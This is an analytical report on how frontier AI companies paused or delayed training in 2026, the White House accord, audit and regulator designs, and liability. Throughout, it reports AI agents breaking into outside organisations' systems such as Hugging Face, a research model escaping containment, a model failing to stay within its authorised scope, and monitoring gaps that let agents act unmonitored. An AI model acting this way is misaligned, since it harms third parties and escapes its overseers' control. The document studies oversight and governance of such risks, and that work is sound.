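In April, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the general public. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences that the company considered it too dangerous to release.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web, Fable 5 came first on all the major benchmarks and for a short time put Anthropic well ahead of its rivals in publicly available AI, so the company did not lose its position by waiting. As part of the safeguards, Anthropic had also been quietly downgrading certain requests to the new model, but it changed course within two days, after users criticised it.

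On 12 June the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its companion model, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for several weeks to comply, and officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. The government required the suspensions and the delay, so neither was self-restraint.

### Pauses after incidents

In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

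OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward signal for success. The company wanted time to isolate its test environments better and to monitor more of its training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout.

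OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The permanent costs may be larger, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for monitored work.

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks because of two incidents, according to Fortune reporter Nolan (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents, and briefly paused its own tests.

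OpenAI paused again in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links this pause to an incident on 20 September, when a research model reached the internet without permission. This time the company stopped training its most capable models altogether. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost", but again gave no figure.

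### Delays without an incident

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level of danger in its safety framework, in a coming model called Astra. It based this on its own tests and expert assessments. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required this.

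The Astra delay may be less voluntary than it looks, since California's SB 53 fines large developers that do not follow their published frameworks. But a company has some choice over which promises the law covers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. Only a handful of partners got its most advanced hacking functions, according to Fortune (2026). Three days later the company published two posts that were hard to reconcile. In one, its chief scientist wrote that no AI company had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended, well enough to keep scaling at full speed. In the other, OpenAI reported that its research staff now used 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day they worked themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s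 chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the second post as evidence against a slowdown.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The series continued, and a chart that OpenAI published later includes a GPT-6.2, according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

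Meta's case is the least documented. In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed the rollout of its model Muse by several months to strengthen safety and security, without first asking other companies to do the same. He described this as part of Meta's routine work, according to Free Press Journal.

Anthropic went furthest without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next generation of models, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic wants to protect the models' weights better and improve their alignment, and that it will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that screens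 for misuse, which has delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following. Amodei called the delays costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had still released models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

Anthropic also has a rule on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. When it finishes training a model that goes beyond the current frontier, it now waits 14 days before using that model in research on better ones, Constantin reports. It introduced the rule a few weeks after saying it had reached its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

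| Step | Followed an incident? | Length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Mythos Preview from the public | No | About two months | Version with safeguards released in June |
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Yes | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Over |
| Anthropic pauses some training and tests | Yes | Several weeks for training | Training pause over |
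| OpenAI delays Astra | No | About four weeks | Released with limits |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Yes | 11 days | Over |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Open-ended | Shelved |
| Meta delays Muse | None mentioned | Several months | Not stated |
| Anthropic delays its next model | No | At least six weeks | In force |
| Anthropic pauses general releases | No | Until screening improves | In force |
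| Anthropic bars new models from AI research | No | 14 days per model | In force |

The three pauses that followed incidents all interrupted training already under way, while the other steps mostly affected products not yet on sale or training that had not begun. A company finds it easier to put off something nobody is using yet. Pausing after an incident works only if the first incident is mild enough to learn from.

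### How much is six weeks?

Amodei defended the length of Anthropic's delay by pointing out that American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or more than two thirds of a two-month lead. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese companies are generally six to twelve months behind, so six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of the lead over them.

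These percentages are probably too high as a measure of what Anthropic gives up. Its smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay, as Amodei acknowledges in a note that UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. Rivals have lost time too. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, and in a race only the difference counts. (The pauses affected different stages of training, so subtracting 25 days from Anthropic's 42 gives only a rough idea.)

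Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which safety work raises the safe level of capability, helps show what the delay achieves. Suppose capability rises by 1 unit a week and the safe level by half a unit. During a six-week delay, capability stops rising and the safe level gains 3 units on it. Once training resumes at full speed, capability again rises half a unit a week faster than the safe level, so the gain is gone after another six weeks. A single delay therefore postpones the problem by a fixed amount. Moving more than 100 people to safety work could matter more, because the safe level might then rise faster.

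The 14-day rule, by contrast, applies again to each new model. If Anthropic takes six months between frontier models, 14 days is about 8 per cent of that time. If AI research by AI cut the interval to four weeks, 14 days would be half of it. The rule would thus become stricter as self-improvement sped up, which would give the company more reason to drop it. The rule also lets Anthropic use its previous models for research during the wait.

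### The race to the top

Amodei believes that good practice can spread without a law, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". His November essay describes three ways this works. Companies can adopt safety techniques that a rival has published, they can copy responsible practices because these attract the best staff, and published analyses of risk help the public judge the whole industry. He puts most weight on recruitment, because rivals take an interest in a practice once they lose recruits over it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

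The best recent evidence that AI companies imitate each other's restraint is the pledge to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic made in September and OpenAI matched soon afterwards. The August pauses are weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after similar incidents that month, so alarm at the incidents explains the pauses at least as well as imitation does.

Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this tension undermines Amodei's theory. He argues that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that its rivals copy both. He believes the industry's best practice is still woefully inadequate, so spreading it does not make up for the extra speed. Amodei concedes that a company can race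 to the top from second place, though less powerfully, so Mowshowitz sees little need for Anthropic to be in front.

His smaller but clever objection is that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values whether or not they care about them, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits want. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway.

Mowshowitz also disputes Amodei's account of Anthropic's record. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz asks how the company would find that out, and why anyone should expect it to stop.

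The first objection depends on how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, which is hard to estimate. A defender could say OpenAI and Google would have raced anyway. The record supports the complaint about consistency. In 2026 Anthropic kept its two military limits at great expense, but it withdrew its pause pledge the same week it defended those limits.

Recruits and customers can reward a company for a published policy or a refused contract, but not for how well it monitors its training runs, which they cannot see. The race to the top may therefore improve the visible parts of safety more than the rest. Amodei does not claim that the race is enough, and he now says that only a law can secure widespread compliance.

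### Zuckerberg's market argument

In September, Zuckerberg argued against calls to pause. He said users will resist AI agents that do not do what they intend, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind its competitors. He also said companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm, and he presented Muse as proof that a company will delay a model for its own reasons. He added that Meta uses most of its computing power to serve users instead of improving its own AI systems recursively. He considers this one of the safer paths and said other companies could choose it too.

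An unreliable agent is a bad product. A customer whose agent deletes the wrong files will switch to another company even without a regulator's involvement, so companies have a strong incentive to fix the failures that their own customers notice.

People who don't use a product can't protect themselves from it by choosing a better one. Hugging Face, for example, was not a user of the agents that broke into its systems. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The July incidents also happened during testing, before any customer could reject the agents. A user might even be pleased with an agent that completed a task by breaking into someone else's system.

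Liability is supposed to cover these cases, but victims have to discover the damage, trace it to a company and win in court. Suppose a safety check costs $3 million and prevents $10 million of damage to strangers. If victims succeed one time in five, skipping the check costs the company $2 million on average, less than the check itself, so a company that cares only about profit will skip it. The lawsuits over teenagers and social media show that liability can eventually cost Meta billions, but also how long that can take. Like fines, liability is weakest against the worst disasters, which no company could pay for.

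The Muse delay is evidence that companies sometimes delay releases when no law requires it. It does not show that users caused the delay, since Zuckerberg has not said that customers were about to reject the model. A company also loses less by delaying a model for several months if that model is not competing for first place.

### What the staff wrote

Both arguments conflict with what many employees of these companies say about their own industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition with 1,386 signatures, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the growth of AI capabilities, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, and the petition does not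 commit anyone to slowing down.

The signatories include people who decide how fast their companies develop AI, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Meta's director of alignment and risk also signed, although her chief executive says the market already rewards alignment. The letter also suits the companies by moving responsibility for a slowdown from them to governments.

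Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some training on its own. But the letter describes pressure, and a company under pressure can still slow down a little. The training pauses of August and September lasted weeks, which is less than the few months that Amodei says separate the leading companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic said in June that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on. Anthropic said a worthwhile pause needed several well-resourced companies, with rules for starting, ending and overseeing it.

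Not every signatory wanted to wait for governments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped companies would begin designing ways to coordinate voluntarily. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

OpenAI said on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The statement appeared in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and the company, and was reported in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In a Stag Hunt, a company needs to know this because caution is worthwhile only if the others are cautious too. OpenAI and Anthropic were probably both holding back training for part of August, but Anthropic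 did not say so publicly until around the start of September. If OpenAI was deciding in August whether caution was safe, it had to do so without public confirmation that its closest rival was being cautious.

According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei announced his delay. A company that sees a rival advertising what it has just restricted has good reason to ask how long it can keep the restriction.

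### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are meant to supply the missing information, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some. According to Mowshowitz, however, the companies have not fully kept the pledge, because they let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee. That access would reveal valuable trade secrets, which even a company with nothing to hide about safety has reason to protect.

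INPO's inspectors had an easier start in this respect because nuclear operators hardly competed, while AI companies compete on the research that an evaluator would need to see. Strict confidentiality could reduce the problem, but it would also make it harder for the public to learn what the evaluators found.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that assess AI risks, reported that their pilot review inside OpenAI earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses. One could have let AI agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

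Zuckerberg says Meta's AI laboratory already uses outside reviewers in several areas, and he wants a larger and more diverse supply of them. Using reviewers in chosen areas is a looser arrangement than letting them work like employees, because the company decides what they see.

### What outsiders can check

The public can confirm that a model has been released, but not whether a company is training one, because training happens inside private data centres. Customers know that Astra came out on 3 September with its most powerful hacking functions restricted, because they can try to use them. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not know that the pause was over. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only once it could already say how long it had lasted.

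A postponed start is harder still to verify. Outsiders would need to know that Anthropic would otherwise have begun pretraining in November, and only the company has that schedule. A company waiting for chips could describe its delay the same way. The delayed launches are just as hard to verify, unless Anthropic had already announced their dates. Outsiders can eventually check whether Anthropic's next model appears later than its usual release pace would suggest, but a late release could have other causes.

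Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the federal review of new models was voluntary and that its details were not public. OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the Astra delay.

OpenAI has published its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to each piece of text that comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a lower figure means better prediction. If the model gave two pieces probabilities of one half and one eighth, their geometric mean would be one quarter and the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely options each time. If every company published its perplexity over time, rivals could see roughly who was still advancing, and a long pause in pretraining might show up as a flat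 stretch in the curve.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, so OpenAI gave up a small advantage by publishing them. Mowshowitz welcomed the figures but raised two problems. Perplexity covers only pretraining, so it would have missed both of OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning. It also depends on how a company cuts text into pieces. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 64. If one treats the word as two pieces and the other as three, their perplexities on that word are 8 and 4, although they predicted it equally well. Companies would have to agree on the same text and way of counting before the curves could be compared, and someone outside the companies would have to run the test.

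## The White House accord and self-regulation under government supervision, September to November 2026

On 29 September 2026, during OpenAI's second training pause, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document promising internal controls and outside audits. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

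When reporters asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding", according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The signers wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology changes.

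### The four layers

The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The most basic layer is a company's own controls. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should make sure the models do not hack into other systems.

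According to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, good monitoring might have cut short the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents operated for three days. But OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test in which the attack began, and monitoring would not have helped if it was disabled too. The accord's clause on monitoring mentions training and deployment but not testing. The clause on hacking has no such limit, so it probably covers tests.

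An internal team should then check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. It could catch a misconfigured filter, for instance, or alerts that nobody reads. Seven of the twelve safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 had nothing on internal audit, so this is a bigger change than it sounds.

Next, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Outside reviewers can find new weaknesses, as METR and Redwood did in their pilot review at OpenAI. Under the accord, however, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that every control works even if the company lacks essential safeguards.

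*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a wider check that also covers how a company uses its models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. The paper proposes a scale of assurance levels so that readers know what a given audit can and cannot establish, and recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The accord has no such scale, so a two-day document review and a six-month stay inside the company could both count as an audit.

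Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. The clause on outside auditors does not require embedding experts, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already pledged separately.

Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors should receive reports from the control teams and the auditors, and make sure managers fix the problems found. An auditor worried about a model can then go to the committee, even if the chief executive wants to release the model on time. How well this works depends on the board's independence, which is limited at Meta because Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him.

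### What the signers left open

A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which negotiates security agreements with private companies, examined the accord's wording in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security Newswire). CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The official says a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove them false. The companies use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

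This reading is slightly too harsh, because the accord also states that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A company that never hired an outside auditor would plainly have broken that commitment, though one that hired a weak auditor would not have.

The accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and it does not require companies to publish what their auditors find. Adjei, in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, points out that companies will choose their own auditors and that their own boards will review the findings. Publication matters for competition as well as for public trust, because in a Stag Hunt a company needs to verify that its rival is being cautious. It cannot do that through an auditor who reports only to the rival's board.

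Trump said the companies were "really going to be policing each other", but none of the four layers has the companies inspect each other, as nuclear operators do through their institute.

Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir did not sign the accord, although all three had made the voluntary commitments of 2023. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed.

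The accord does not require companies to report what they do under it, so their compliance is hard to judge. The best-documented outside checks of that autumn did not result from the accord. METR and Redwood's review was a pilot from earlier in the year, and Anthropic's embedded evaluators came from its own pledge. The promised meetings on standards could be the most useful part of the accord, because auditors need standards to audit against. But standards that the signers write among themselves will probably reflect what they already do.

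### Is a flexible promise better than none?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. He values its flexibility, which lets companies choose auditors without waiting for the government to license any. He also notes that the FTC could use its rule on deception against a company that broke its promise.

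A good practical argument supports this flexibility. Few people know how to audit a frontier model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists rapid growth in the number of auditors as one condition for its plan to work. A licensing system introduced too early could certify a handful of firms and lock in their methods while the technology changed.

Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, had written *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for the Brookings Institution before the accord.

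Londono and Wheeler describe the same feature. A company's freedom to choose its methods is easier to defend than its freedom to choose its auditor, because we have more experience of what goes wrong when companies hire whichever auditor they like. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required independent directors of listed companies, instead of managers, to appoint the auditor. It also set up a supervised board to inspect audit firms and made chief executives who knowingly certify false accounts liable to prison. The accord's board committee resembles the first of these reforms, but the accord has nothing like the other two.

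An adviser to the nuclear operators' institute makes a different case for industry review in the Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). The adviser says regulation involves both learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules. The institute does the first, which the adviser says industry experts do better than officials who don't know what to look for. AI companies may not want to lend key staff to inspect rivals, but the adviser thinks enough engineers worry about AI safety to staff a separate body. The adviser concedes that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will step in, and that the American government seems to have lost the ability to step in credibly.

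Sanger quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic. Buchanan said the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode.

### The Federal Trade Commission

If promises work because of the threat of government action, the FTC is the most obvious source of that threat. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but the agency can demand documents that the accord lets companies withhold.

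The FTC's chairman has also warned that safety rules can protect established companies. AI Central makes a similar argument about mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, which require lawyers and compliance staff that the leading companies can afford. The argument is weaker for rules that exempt small companies, as SB 53 does, and weaker still for actions against broken promises, which impose no costs on start-ups that made no promises.

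The chairman's position is consistent, but if the FTC enforces promises and distrusts rules, a developer that makes no promises faces neither enforcement nor rules.

### FINRA, the securities industry's regulator

Several proposals try to close that gap with a private body that a government authorises and oversees. The most developed American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers. A 1938 law allowed brokers to regulate themselves through associations supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA was formed in 2007, when the largest of these associations merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

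FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but a brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to it. It writes rules, which normally need the SEC's approval, and it tests brokers before they can work. It inspects more than 3,000 firms and can fine, suspend or expel them, or ban individuals from the industry for life. A broker can appeal these penalties to the SEC and then to a federal court.

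FINRA's members fund it through compulsory fees based on factors such as their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects. This gives it nearly the opposite incentives to TRUSTe, the privacy seal company, which earned its fee only when it approved a website. Brokers sometimes complain that FINRA is too eager to punish. No single member can threaten its budget by leaving, because a brokerage that left would have to stop dealing with the public.

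FINRA has still missed enormous frauds. Its predecessor and the SEC both examined the brokerage of Bernard Madoff, who ran a fake investment business for many years before he confessed in December 2008. Madoff had held senior posts in the predecessor association. FINRA argued that its authority covered his brokerage but not the advisory business where the fraud took place. FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A review committee of FINRA's own board reported in 2009 that staff had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005.

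These failures show that inspectors with strong powers can overlook a problem just outside their remit. A government agency might not have done better, since the SEC missed the same frauds.

In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington also ruled that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body can use by itself. An AI regulator built on the same model probably could not make the final decision to shut a company down.

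### Google's organisation, Ball's certificates and California's auditors

Google has proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization. Like FINRA, it would be funded by industry and supervised by the government, but developers would certify themselves. Demis Hassabis, who had recently stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, was working on a related plan for a standard-setting body run as a public-private partnership. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that Hassabis's plan would give AI companies too much influence over how the body is run, financed and organised.

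FINRA suggests a partial answer to Ramos, since compulsory fees and government approval of the rules limit that influence. But FINRA has thousands of members. If six developers shared the cost of an AI regulator equally, each would supply about 17 per cent of its budget, and the regulator's staff would have few other employers in the industry to move to.

Self-certification is harder to defend. Sanger notes that Boeing cannot approve its own planes, and the government does make the final decision on a new design. However, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Delegation can work when the government has enough experts to notice what the company leaves out, but fewer officials understand frontier AI than understand aircraft.

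Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked at the White House, set out a competing design in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

1. A government commission would license private bodies that had technical expertise and were independent of the industry.
2. Each body would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose to apply for its certificate.
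3. The body would audit each certified developer regularly.
4. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful.
5. The body could withdraw a certificate, and the commission could withdraw the body's licence if it ignored violations.

Ball's design makes certification attractive but not compulsory, and it lets several bodies try different standards, so one bad standard would not bind everyone. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient body, as websites that wanted little scrutiny could choose TRUSTe over its stricter rival. The commission's power to cancel a licence is supposed to prevent this. But the commission would need expertise in AI to recognise a lenient audit, and Ball doubts that a central regulator could have it.

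California addressed part of this problem in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AI Central describes the result as the first state framework for independent AI auditing, and reports that OpenAI dropped its opposition to the bills that week. AB 1405 originally required certain AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. The accord has no equivalent, so anyone can claim to be an AI auditor. SB 813 began in 2025 with something close to Ball's bargain, in which bodies chosen by the state would certify AI systems and a certificate would help the developer defend itself in injury lawsuits. The enacted laws may differ from these original versions, because California often changes AI bills heavily before passing them, as it did with SB 53.

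### What legal protection is worth

Ball's bargain depends on how much developers have to fear from lawsuits. A White House task force is looking at existing liability law. Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argues in *Slippery slop* that this law already applies to AI companies. She points out that product liability covers dangerous or defective goods, that tort law (the law on civil wrongs) forbids negligence, and that executives can be personally liable. Several judges have let such cases against AI companies proceed at an early stage. She wants state and federal enforcers to act on the Hugging Face attack immediately, and Congress to consider mandatory testing and independent supervision.

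Khan is right that the companies are already subject to the law, but some of it fits AI agents badly. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and it is not obvious that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack. Negligence law fits better, but a court would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, and there are few agreed standards to guide it. The standards that the accord's signers have promised to write could therefore matter in court. A company would look careless if it ignored them and would have a defence if it followed them, even if they were too weak.

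Ball's certificate would protect developers from legal claims. Many would pay for it if existing law exposes them to large claims, but otherwise it offers them little.

### One release under four systems

Suppose an invented company, Alder, tests a new model and finds that in 4 of every 1,000 runs the model leaves the computer system it was told to stay in. Fixing this would take three months and cost $300 million in lost profit. A manager records the test as passed.

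| | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who can stop the release | What a false certificate costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Alder's own team and an auditor it chooses | Alder | Alder's managers and board | No penalty under the accord; possibly an FTC order |
| Google's organisation | Alder | Alder; industry pays for the organisation | Before release, Alder | Whatever penalties the organisation or the government can impose |
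| Ball's private bodies | A licensed body that Alder chooses | Alder, through fees | Alder, though it may have to release without protection | Loss of legal protection |
| A body modelled on FINRA | The body's examiners | All developers, through compulsory fees | The body, by suspending Alder, with government review | Fines, suspension, a ban for the manager |

Under the accord, Alder's internal team might notice the false record and tell the board. If it didn't, the law would do little to deter Alder. Even if the false record also broke Alder's published safety framework, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Alder gains 300 times that by not waiting.

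With self-certification, the result depends on detection and penalties after release. If the organisation discovers one false certificate in four, the penalty must exceed $1.2 billion for lying to cost Alder more on average than the delay.

Ball's protection can also give a company a reason to lie. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that customers exploit the flaw and do $2 billion of damage, which Alder would have to pay for without protection. Releasing the model without a certificate then costs Alder $100 million on average, less than the $300 million cost of waiting, so Alder releases it. If the expected claims were $400 million instead, Alder would wait rather than release the model without a certificate. But if victims discovered a false certificate only half the time, releasing the model with one would cost $200 million on average, which is cheaper than waiting. Legal protection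 can therefore reward a careful company, but it needs a separate penalty for lying.

A body like FINRA could ban a manager who lied from the industry for life. The manager gains perhaps a bonus from an early release, so even a modest chance of discovery might be enough to deter lying. This power to punish individuals is probably the most useful feature to copy. FINRA is a less helpful example for stopping a release, because it supervises firms and brokers and does not normally approve each investment before they sell it. An AI regulator would need an extra power to hold back a model, and its examiners would need to understand the model within weeks.

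Each of the four checks could come too late. Alder's model was already leaving its system during tests, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers themselves, as it often does with companies in finance and insurance, instead of particular models or uses. They point out that a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software and computing power around the model, and that legal definitions of a dangerous model quickly go out of date. Rules for the whole company could also cover what it does with a model before anyone applies for a certificate. But supervisors would need continuous access to a company's research, which AI companies have so far been reluctant to give even to evaluators they invited.

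## What each company asks of the law, August to December 2026

The largest AI developers disagree about whether anyone outside a company should be able to block a model. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the start of November. They called slowing or stopping development the companies' most consequential disagreement. Anthropic wants a public authority to be able to block a model, while Meta rejects review before release. OpenAI wants mandatory rules but has not said who would enforce the limits it proposes.

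### Anthropic's five principles

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The July attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, because OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

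He also explained that companies would use the extra time to study how current models misbehave. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. He believes that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. But that is far longer than Anthropic's own six-week delay, so his plan depends on getting the other developers to slow down too.

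On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describe them as follows.

1. Developers must assess a model's risks before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test and audit models, and could block an unsafe one.
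3. Independent evaluators must work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A developer must wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build a more capable one.
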